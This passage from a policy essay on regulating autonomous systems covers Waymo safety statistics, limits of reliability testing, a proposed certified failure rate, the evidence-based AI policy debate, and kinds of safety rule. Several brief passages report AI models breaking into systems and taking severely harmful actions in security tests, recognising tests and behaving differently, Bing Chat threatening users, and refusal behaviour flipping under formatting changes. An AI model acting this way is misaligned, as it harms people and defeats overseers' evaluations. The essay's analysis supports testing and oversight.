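Where the interval includes 1, the data cannot show whether Waymo is better or worse than people. In this study that applies to being hit from behind and to crashes with pedestrians or cyclists, and there are too few miles to judge deaths. An average human driver covering the same distance would also have had no fatal crash about one time in three. By the rule of three, Waymo's rate of involvement in fatal crashes could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, against about 2.2 for the human drivers. (These figures count vehicles in fatal crashes, so they are not comparable with the national rate, which counts deaths.)

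More miles have since settled some of this. Waymo now reports 9 crashes with injured cyclists where it would expect 65 from human drivers, and 7 with injured pedestrians where it would expect 93. But the numbers are small again in each new city. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues had two crashes, which put Waymo 3% above the human rate. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have. In Atlanta, it reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) mentions that a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 such crashes there over the first 5.4 million miles. By June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. An average driver would have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Los Angeles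 either, but human drivers would have had about ten there, so luck is a poor explanation.

### Objections to the comparison

About half the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect in federal data covering all operators of driverless cars. People were hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag figures support this reply, since they show much the same reduction as the injury figures. The 42% also should not be subtracted from Waymo's reduction in how often crashes happen, because Jang measured how harmful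 crashes are once they happen.

The choice of benchmark makes a bigger difference. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and weights the figure towards the busy districts its cars serve, whereas the institute used only reported crashes and averaged over the wider urban area. The institute also dropped from Waymo's crash count any injury crashes it judged too slight for a police report, such as those where someone complained of pain but left the scene. Waymo's method gives a reduction of 90% and the institute's gives 76%. Both are large, so the direction of the result is not in much doubt, but a regulator should be wary of quoting either figure as exact.

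Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people do does not make a system safe, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo accepts that its statistics do not define "safe enough" and makes that judgment in its internal safety case. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that made a tougher comparison, with drivers of recent car models, and found that Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

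Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is fair for city streets, but it doesn't measure safety on freeways, where the construction-zone incidents led California to bar the cars.

### What weakens the sums

The rule of three assumes a fixed rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. It pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller groups give weaker statistics and that researchers have long pooled data on different makers' automatic brakes. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge the service so far, but it is little help in judging next month's release. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, so after a month without a death, the upper bound on a new release's death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, thirteen times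 the 2022 national rate. Crash counts also would not have exposed the August 2025 release that sent cars past school buses, because none of those passes ended in a collision.

A good record in one city may not carry over to another with heavier rain, snow or different junctions. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their results to future cities or to other companies. Nobody can check the other companies in the same way, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

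Unreported crashes affect both sides of the comparison. Without the 32% correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The companies' data also has problems because they write their own crash reports. Waymo's serious-injury count depends on police reports too, and the company marks a case "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. Only three cases are confirmed, so a few unknown ones could change the percentage noticeably.

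Simulation can test a system on rare events that it has not met on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such results depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces sensors and other people's reactions, and UN rules for automated driving require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. Even a faithful simulator can omit the conditions that cause a failure. Waymo's software might well have handled an unlit traffic signal correctly in a simulation of one car, but that simulation would not have shown the backlog of calls to remote staff that occurred in San Francisco.

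### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target for a critical function such as flight control is no more than one failure in a billion hours. At an average speed of 25 mph, the 2022 death rate on American roads works out to about one death in 3 million hours of driving. The aviation target is therefore about 300 times stricter, and it applies to a single function.

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why testing cannot confirm such a low probability of failure. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take over 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

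They also considered ways around the problem. Engineers might record how a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one older experiment, removing the first six bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once 23 bugs were removed, but the last of them would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. Alternatively, several teams could write the same program separately, so that if one version fails, another may still work. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives the chance that they all fail together only if they fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm that at such low rates.

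Aviation regulators get around the problem by requiring a strict development process, in which engineers trace every requirement through to code and tests. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, repeat the claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified this way. The claim counts only software that departs from its specification, so it excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In those crashes, the flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, which its specification allowed. A learned component has no full specification to trace, so regulators cannot simply apply aviation's process to it.

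Less ambitious claims about reliability can be justified. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) accepts that measuring reliability will not be practical for every system, but argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. In that case, it argues, merely following a standard could mean missing a chance to reduce risk.

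### Cheap trials of software agents

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their billion-to-one target takes only 16 days. Many software agents are closer to this case than to flight control, since a developer can run thousands of trials in parallel. By the rule of three, 30,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below one in 10,000. That may still be too high, since a service that completes a million tasks a day could fail 100 times daily and be consistent with the test.

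The runs also have to be independent. Thirty thousand attempts at the same 50 tasks provide little evidence about how a system will handle a different task. Small changes of wording can also change the results. Levy and Perl cite work in which minor formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Someone must also judge whether each run failed, which Butler and Finelli noted can take longer than the run itself. Failures can still be missed, as when Anthropic's first search of its security tests overlooked a set of records that contained another break-in.

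The hardest condition to meet is that the trials resemble real use, because an agent's failure rate depends on the tasks it receives. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in only a handful of its many security runs, yet Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in most runs of the later test for the same fault. Neither rate predicts what the model would do in an accounts department. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, as the newer ones did in the later test, and may behave differently when they think the consequences are real. Trials on copies of customers' actual tasks, with realistic permissions, would be better evidence than a larger number of artificial trials.

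### A certified failure rate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want regulators to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk and test systems against it. In the first stage of their proposal, a public authority sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation, ε, that a system must tolerate. They compare δ to a speed limit, because in both cases society accepts some accidents in exchange for something useful. In the second stage, a statistical test computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The tester needs no access to the model's internals and can repeat the test after every update.

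For a network that detects pedestrians, the test works as follows:

1. The tester draws a sample of images that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each image, a program called RoMA makes many randomly altered copies within ε, for example with glare or sensor noise.
3. RoMA records the network's highest score for a wrong answer on each copy, and checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they do not, it rescales them and checks again.
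4. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.
5. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

On small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimate came within 1% of that count in under 16 minutes. The paper's main example, an emergency braking system for cars, is worked through in outline, without data from a real system. It takes aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divides it among failures caused by glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise.

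The sampling in this procedure has a serious gap because the tester starts from correctly classified images. A pedestrian whom the network misses in a clear picture never counts toward the failure rate. The altered copies also stay close to the original images, so the test cannot reveal failures in scenes that nobody photographed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random copies may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and that the certificate does not cover conditions outside the chosen range.

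The sample would also have to be impossibly large. Levy and Perl say that a developer can calculate its size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality. For a failure limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the network handles every one perfectly. At a million images a second, the test would take over 70,000 years. With 10,000 images, the margin of error alone is about 1.5%. The authority's limit would also have to be converted, because it is per hour and the test measures failures per image. A camera system that processes ten images a second would need a far lower limit per image than per hour.

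RoMA could avoid some of this testing by fitting a bell curve to estimate failures too rare to observe, but its certificate then depends on the extreme end of the curve. A one-in-a-billion failure lies six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 1,000 scores seldom contains anything beyond four, so the normality check can confirm only that the middle of the distribution looks right. RoMA's accuracy on the small networks does not resolve this, because an error of a fraction of a percentage point hardly matters if the failure rate is 5% but is millions of times larger than the limit in the braking example.

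For language models, the assumption often fails. When testers change random characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, the scores frequently do not follow a bell curve, even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures, but Levy and Perl accept that these estimates cannot support a formal certificate. One of their remedies is to test a different kind of variation, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning, for which the scores usually do follow a bell curve. A regulator should be reluctant to accept this substitution, because users will still make typing errors.

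The first stage is worth keeping because it does not depend on any of this. It requires an authority to state publicly how much failure it will accept, and the authority could then check modest limits by counting failures. The authority would draw its own test cases from recorded use, keep them secret from the developer, and count every failure, including clear images that the network gets wrong. If the system passed 3,000 independent cases without a failure, the authority could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in 1,000, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. After an update, the authority would need new cases, because a developer who has seen the old ones can train the system to pass them.

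## When to require a practice before its value is proven

Testing alone can rarely show that a system is safe, and it is even harder to show that one practice made it safer. Waymo's crash record reflects the combined effect of everything the company does, so nobody can tell from it how much the simulations, the internal reviews or the limits on where the cars drive contributed. A regulator who wants every company to adopt one of these practices will usually have to decide before anyone has measured its effect.

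*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts wrote this review of the science, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries. It warns that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. It recommends no particular policy. In July, a United Nations scientific panel described the same problem and warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

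### The dispute over evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The same month, 17 researchers took a more general version of that position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what older tools such as search engines already pose. They also proposed agreeing in advance on a blueprint that would match possible future conditions to policy responses, so that people who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does.

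Bommasani and colleagues did not define "highly committal". They supported research into transparency requirements, a possible registry of capable models and a system for reporting harmful events, so they were not asking governments to do nothing until the science is settled.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a high bar for evidence favours the harms that are easiest to measure. Researchers can easily count openly abusive statements by a language model, but subtle bias is much harder to detect. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published an account of their cause. A danger that has not yet occurred leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the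 tenth. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since at 95% confidence they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

In their reply, Casper and colleagues also question who produces the evidence. Most computer science professors have worked for large technology companies or taken their money, and tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 researchers had business affiliations their article did not list. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument for a high standard.

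Their main proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels soon, because labels produce the missing information.

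Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for rules of this second kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their most advanced models whether or not they release them. Eight objectives require developers to put things in writing:

- what a model is for, and basic facts such as its size
- the developer's own risk assessment
- an independent assessment
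- plans to reduce the risks
- what the developer observes after release
- security measures
- the computing power used
- procedures for shutting the model down

The public would see redacted copies of these documents, the authorities would see full copies, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining three objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the 15 objectives and the United States fully met one. None of the seven jurisdictions in the paper fully required an independent assessment.

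The emphasis on documents is meant to counter a legal incentive not to write hazards down. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about recording hazards, because an opponent can use the document in court. A company that looks hard for dangers therefore creates evidence against itself, much as Reed and colleagues found with monitoring. If every company has to produce the same documents, none can protect itself by leaving hazards unrecorded.

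Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the 15 objectives would burden developers. They reply that paperwork costs far less than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts. But they give no cost estimates, and promises from three very large companies are little evidence of what a small supplier could afford. The second objection is that information gathered now will lead to stricter rules and lawsuits later. They accept that this may happen, but only if the people who decide find the information persuasive, and they see no reason to keep a democracy from knowing about the products it uses. This is a good answer for the public, but it will not reassure a company that expects to be sued.

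The two sides have since moved closer together. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduces a 2025 paper in *Science* by many of the same 17 researchers. It acknowledges that the tobacco industry used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. It also recommends that governments get evidence sooner by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and protecting independent researchers from legal action.

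Several of them also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with past cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. They also argue that early choices are hard to undo, citing the internet, where initial technical decisions persisted after their risks became clear. The report takes no position on any particular bill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, likewise asks governments for reporting systems that generate evidence.

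Rules that produce information now have fairly broad support. Rules that tell engineers how to work are harder to judge, and the distinction between process and substance helps less with them. A duty to test how each software release handles school buses regulates process, but so would a duty to drive each release a billion miles before customers use it, which would put an end to new releases. For any rule, a regulator has to ask how much of a burden it would impose and whether it can be undone.

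### What companies volunteer

A regulator who waits for evidence relies on someone to supply it. American agencies usually publish a proposal and invite written comments from anyone. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, along with the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

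About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

Earlier researchers had warned that businesses could gain control over regulators by flooding them with technical material, but Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments. They think the shortage of sources is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. However, citation counts are a rough measure, because they do not show how good a source is or whether it influenced the agency, and a company site counted as a "website" may contain a serious technical report. The counts also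 leave out the unpublished test results and operating data that regulators most need from companies. Still, the study gives regulators no reason to expect that companies will provide these in response to a request for comments.

Evidence does not always improve with time. Bengio and colleagues report that safety tests before release have become less reliable because more models can now distinguish a test from real use. A regulator who postpones a decision should therefore be able to name the study that will inform the decision and say when its results are due.

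### A worked decision

Suppose a regulator is considering a practice that would cost companies $20 million a year. There is a 30% chance that it works and would prevent $100 million of harm a year; otherwise it would prevent none. A free two-year study would show whether it works. The regulator counts costs and benefits over ten years, without discounting later years.

If the regulator requires the practice for all ten years and never studies it, the average benefit is $30 million a year and the cost is $20 million. The net gain is $10 million a year, or $100 million in total.

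If the regulator waits for the study, it doesn't require the practice for two years. There is then a 30% chance of gaining $80 million a year for the remaining eight years, which is worth 0.3 × 8 × $80 million, or $192 million. If the study shows that the practice fails, the regulator never requires it and companies pay nothing.

The regulator can also require the practice immediately, run the study at the same time, and repeal the rule if the practice turns out not to work. That adds the $20 million expected from the first two years to the $192 million from the later ones, for a total of $212 million.

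Many practices also have a starting cost that companies cannot recover, such as the cost of new equipment. The table shows the effect of adding a $50 million starting cost.

| Choice | Value with no starting cost ($ million) | Value with a $50 million starting cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Require now, revise after the study | 212 | 162 |
| Wait for the study | 192 | 177 |
| Require for ten years with no study | 100 | 50 |

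Without the starting cost, acting immediately is best, but only if the study still takes place. If the study needs companies without the practice for comparison, applying the rule to every company at once would prevent the regulator from finding out whether the practice works. The value would then fall from $212 million to $100 million, well below the value of waiting. Starting with half the companies would keep the comparison and earn half of the early gain, for a total of $202 million.

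The regulator must also be willing to repeal the rule if the study finds that the practice is useless. If the rule stays in force, companies waste $20 million a year for eight more years. In this example, requiring the practice immediately is better than waiting only if the chance of repealing a failed rule is above 82%. Few regulators could honestly promise that, so it is safer to write the rule to expire unless it is renewed.

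The starting cost reverses the ranking of the first two choices. Companies are certain to spend the $50 million if the regulator acts immediately, whereas if it waits, they spend it only if the study succeeds, so the expected cost is $15 million. In this example, waiting is better when the unrecoverable starting cost exceeds about $29 million.

### When the chance is a guess or the harm is a catastrophe

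The 30% would probably be somebody's guess, but the regulator can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. Acting immediately is better than waiting if the chance of success is above 20% with no starting cost, or above 36% with the $50 million cost. If the experts' guesses run from 25% to 35%, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision in either case, but it matters in both if the guesses run from 10% to 50%.

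A regulator who trusts none of the guesses can compare the two mistakes. Requiring a useless practice for two years wastes $40 million, or $90 million with the starting cost. Waiting two years to require a practice that works loses $160 million of net benefit. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid the larger mistake would therefore act immediately, with or without the starting cost. But this method ignores probability, so it would also justify practices that almost nobody expects to work. Regulators should use it only when experts cannot narrow the range of guesses.

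Catastrophic harm can also make it impractical to wait for proof. Suppose the $100 million a year in the example is an average, and the real danger is a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion. Counting accidents for two years would no longer show whether the practice works, because there is a 98% chance that none would occur even without it. Waiting was worth $192 million only if the study could show this. The regulator now has to choose between requiring the practice without proof, which is worth $100 million (or $50 million with the starting cost), and never requiring it, which is worth nothing. The better choice is to require it and look for indirect evidence, such as whether it reduces near misses.

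Some harm is also worse than its dollar estimate, because nobody can reverse it or compensate the victims. If the regulator counts the $10 billion accident as five times as bad for this reason, the practice is worth requiring whenever its chance of working is above 4%, or above 5% if the starting cost is included.

This reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the possible disaster is large enough. The regulator should therefore also ask how exactly the practice would prevent the accident, and whether it could cause harm of its own. Waymo's checks with remote staff at unlit traffic signals, for example, helped to block San Francisco's streets during the power cut. If a practice can do damage when it fails, the regulator must subtract that damage from its value and require a higher chance of success to justify it.

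### The cost of delaying a safer technology

A safety rule can also cause deaths if it keeps a safer product out of use. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate this effect in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). They modelled American road deaths in 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people adopted driverless cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much people drove and how safe ordinary cars became.

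In one scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve with experience, become about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. Buyers then trust them and adopt them faster, in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

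The general result depends less on those dates. The full study, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, also tested a policy of waiting until the cars were 75% safer. The permissive policy saved more lives than either stricter one in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in all conditions in the long term.

The case for the permissive policy depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. If a company could make the same progress in simulation or with safety drivers, a delay would do less harm. The policy also requires a regulator to recognise a car that is 10% safer than a person. Showing that from road deaths would take roughly 20 billion miles of driving, compared with 5 billion for a 20% improvement. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when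 a car had reached such a threshold. She also warned that public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right standard was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was a co-founder of the driverless vehicle company Nuro, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the study.

These results are a strong argument against demanding near perfection, but not against every safety requirement. The 520,000 deaths come from a 20-year delay, an average of 26,000 per year of delay. Most practices would delay a service by weeks or months, or not at all, and a regulator should count only the delay a rule causes against it. In the worked example with no starting cost, suppose the practice also slows the service's growth, so the service fails to prevent crashes costing $15 million a year. The yearly cost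 then rises from $20 million to $35 million. Acting immediately is now worth $146 million and waiting is worth $156 million, so the regulator should wait.

Delaying an autonomous system leads to more deaths only if the system is safer than what it replaces. Holding back a system like Autoware.Universe, which crashed about 1,000 times as often as human drivers in its tests, would save lives. Most business software agents save their users time and money, so delaying them postpones those savings but seldom leads to deaths.

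### Five tests for an early mandate

The worked example suggests five tests for a practice whose value is still unproven.

The practice should cost little compared with the harm it might prevent, after adding any harm from delaying a safer service to its cost. If a practice costs $20 million a year and would prevent $100 million of harm a year if it worked, it needs at least a 20% chance of working to justify its cost. If it costs $5 million a year, a 5% chance is enough.

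A practice required before its value is proven should be easy to reverse. Companies can easily stop running a test or filing a report. If the practice requires equipment they cannot resell or a redesign they cannot undo, that is a reason to wait for the study.

A practice required before its value is proven should be useful under many views of the risk. Some experts fear common accidents and others fear rare disasters, and they may never agree on the odds. A regulator can require a practice that helps in both cases without deciding who is right.

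An outsider should be able to check compliance. If half the companies ignore the rule and nobody can tell which, the study will find about half the true effect, and the regulator may repeal a practice that works.

Finally, the practice should produce information that would not otherwise exist. In the example, the study was worth $112 million to a regulator who acted immediately, which is more than the practice was worth without the study.

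Three possible rules for driverless cars show how the tests apply:

| Test | Report miles driven as well as crashes | Test each release against school buses | Fit a named sensor to every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Companies already need mileage data to run a fleet | Moderate, mostly for building realistic scenes | High, since every car needs new hardware |
| Easy reversal | Companies stop filing | Companies drop the test | The money is already spent |
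| Useful under many views | Every crash rate needs a mileage figure | Useful mainly against one known danger | Useful only if poor sensing causes the crashes |
| Outsider can check | Inspectors can compare filings with vehicle records | Inspectors can rerun the test | Inspectors can see the sensor |
| Information gained | Crash rates for every company, which only Waymo's mileage now allows | Which releases fail, and whether the test predicts failures on the road | Little, if every car gets it at once |

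The mileage rule passes all five tests, and a regulator could adopt it now. The school bus test is narrower, but it is cheap enough to require while researchers compare its results with what the cars do on the road. The regulator should not require the sensor until it has been tried on some of the cars, even though compliance with that requirement would be the easiest to check.

A regulator may be right to require a practice meant to prevent a catastrophe even if it is expensive and hard to reverse, because the study it would otherwise wait for may never be possible. The regulator should then put more weight on the other three tests. Without accident counts to show whether the practice works, inspectors at least need to confirm that companies are following it, and the regulator has to use near misses or controlled trials to decide whether to change the rule.

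## What kind of rule to write and how to phase it in

The wording of a safety rule determines who must work out how to make the system safe. If the rule requires every driverless car to carry a specific sensor, the regulator has to know that the sensor works. Requiring every company to study its own hazards shifts most of that work to the company, but the regulator then has to judge how well the company did it.

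### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they control a company's planning, its actions or its results. A management rule controls planning by requiring the company to analyse its own risks, plan for them and show how it has done so. A prescriptive rule controls actions by naming a design feature companies must use or a step they must take. A performance rule sets the required result and lets the company choose how to reach it. Evidence-seeking rules, whose main effect is to produce information about risk, can be any of these three types. For example, a regulator might prescribe a crash-report form or require each company to design its own monitoring.

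To write a good prescriptive rule, the regulator must know which design works on every product the rule covers and expect it to remain a good choice for years. Compliance is easy to check, because an inspector can see whether the part is there. The federal brake standard for cars, in force since 1995, requires a foot pedal, which is useless in a car with no driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the pedal requirement for cars without manual controls. According to a law firm's summary carried by Mondaq (2026), the performance parts of the standard would stay, so every car would still have to stop within the set distance and have a parking brake that holds it on a 20% slope for five minutes.

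A company can also comply fully with a prescriptive rule without removing the danger. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model without those variables can still learn to discriminate using zip codes.

To use a performance rule, a regulator must decide what result is acceptable and be able to measure it at reasonable cost. Stopping distance is easy to measure. Bacteria in meat are harder to measure because perishable products sometimes have to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive. Deaths caused by a driverless car's software are harder still, because the company will have replaced that version of the software long before anyone can count enough deaths to judge it. If the regulator uses a published test instead of measuring the real result, a company can tune its system to pass the test.

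A management rule requires less technical knowledge from the regulator, but the regulator still has to recognise a poor analysis. Inspectors can check that a plan covers the required subjects and that the company's records match it. But a company can write a plan that nobody uses, or leave out a hazard that would be expensive to fix and that inspectors are unlikely to find. Coglianese and Lazer point out that these hidden hazards may be the ones where the regulator most needs the company's expertise.

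They favour a performance rule when the government can measure results cheaply, and a prescriptive rule when the regulated companies work in similar ways with stable technology. The case for a management rule is strongest when neither condition holds.

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is usually in that position, mainly because AI systems and their uses vary too much for fixed rules. They compare management rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore while someone holds the other end. Their argument is persuasive for general-purpose models and software agents, but less so for driverless taxis, which all do much the same job. For taxis, the better argument for management rules is that the software keeps changing and serious crashes are too rare to measure quickly.

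They also leave room for narrow prescriptive rules where both the danger and the remedy are clear. A regulator could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to harm themselves. A similar rule for software agents could make every deletion of live data reversible for 48 hours, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident. Such a rule applies to ordinary code around the model, so the regulator doesn't need to understand the model.

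### Whether companies plan, and whether they follow the plan

Coglianese and Lazer also worked out when a company would plan without being forced to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a study of its operations will find a change that saves it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a remedy that benefits only the public, which the regulator will then make the company adopt at a cost of $2 million. The study's average value falls to minus $100,000, so the company is better off not doing it.

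A regulator who only enforces the plans that companies choose to make may therefore discourage planning. Requiring companies only to plan can work if many of the remedies pay for themselves. Massachusetts, for example, makes companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals plan how to use less, but does not make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But for a driverless taxi company, the remedy may be to withdraw cars from service, which costs it revenue. The regulator then has to require both the analysis and the follow-up, and penalize companies that neglect either.

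Food safety rules show how this double requirement works in practice. Since the late 1990s, American meat, poultry and fish processors have had to identify the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where they can control them, set a limit at each point and record whether they stay within it. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of them, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was sound. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans.

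Food still appears to have become safer. Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that link management rules to reductions in toxic pollution and in illnesses from juice. This suggests that imperfect plans can help. But a five-year queue would make review useless for software that companies replace several times a year, so a regulator should count its qualified reviewers before choosing a management rule.

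Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have prevented a self-driving car from killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 by recommending more night-time tests. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was. This case is weaker evidence than the food record because the missing test is easy to name after an accident.

### One duty written in three ways

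In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told developers to keep their cars from interfering with emergency crews. He explained that crews do not bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off" (Transport Topics, 2026). A regulator could write a duty to stop for emergency vehicles in any of the three forms. The numbers here are illustrative.

- Prescriptive rule: Every driverless car must have two outside microphones and a detector for flashing lights. When either detects an emergency vehicle within 100 metres, the car must pull over to the nearest kerb and stay there until the vehicle has passed.
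- Performance rule: In 300 encounters chosen by the regulator, the car must leave a clear path within ten seconds of the moment when an attentive driver could have seen or heard the emergency vehicle. It must not fail once.
- Management rule: The company must work with the fire, police and ambulance services in each city to identify how its cars could delay them. It must set a limit on delays, test each release against the hazards it finds, record every delay, and name a manager who can suspend service if delays exceed the limit.

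An inspector could check the microphones in minutes. But in a narrow street, a car that pulls over to the nearest kerb may block the fire engine, even though the company has obeyed the rule. The prescriptive version also doesn't cover a silent scene where a firefighter has laid a hose across the road.

The performance version allows any design that clears the path. By the rule of three, 300 successes without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters. The test is fairly strict on good systems, since a car that fails once in 1,000 encounters would have only a 74% chance of passing. Its main weakness is that it depends on which encounters the regulator chooses. If they all involve a fire engine approaching from behind, a company can perfect that manoeuvre and neglect other situations.

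The hose problem is most likely to come up under the management version, because firefighters help write the list. This version is also the easiest to satisfy with paperwork, since a company could hold one meeting with each fire department and set a limit it would never reach.

Combining the versions would work better than using any one alone. The management rule would require companies to find the situations, and the regulator would turn the most common ones into test encounters. The Department of Agriculture did something similar when it added limits on E. coli and salmonella to its management rule for meat. A prescriptive rule is still useful where uniformity matters more than the particular design. For instance, fire crews should not have to learn a different way to move each company's car, so the regulator could require one standard method.

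### What the United States, China and Britain have chosen

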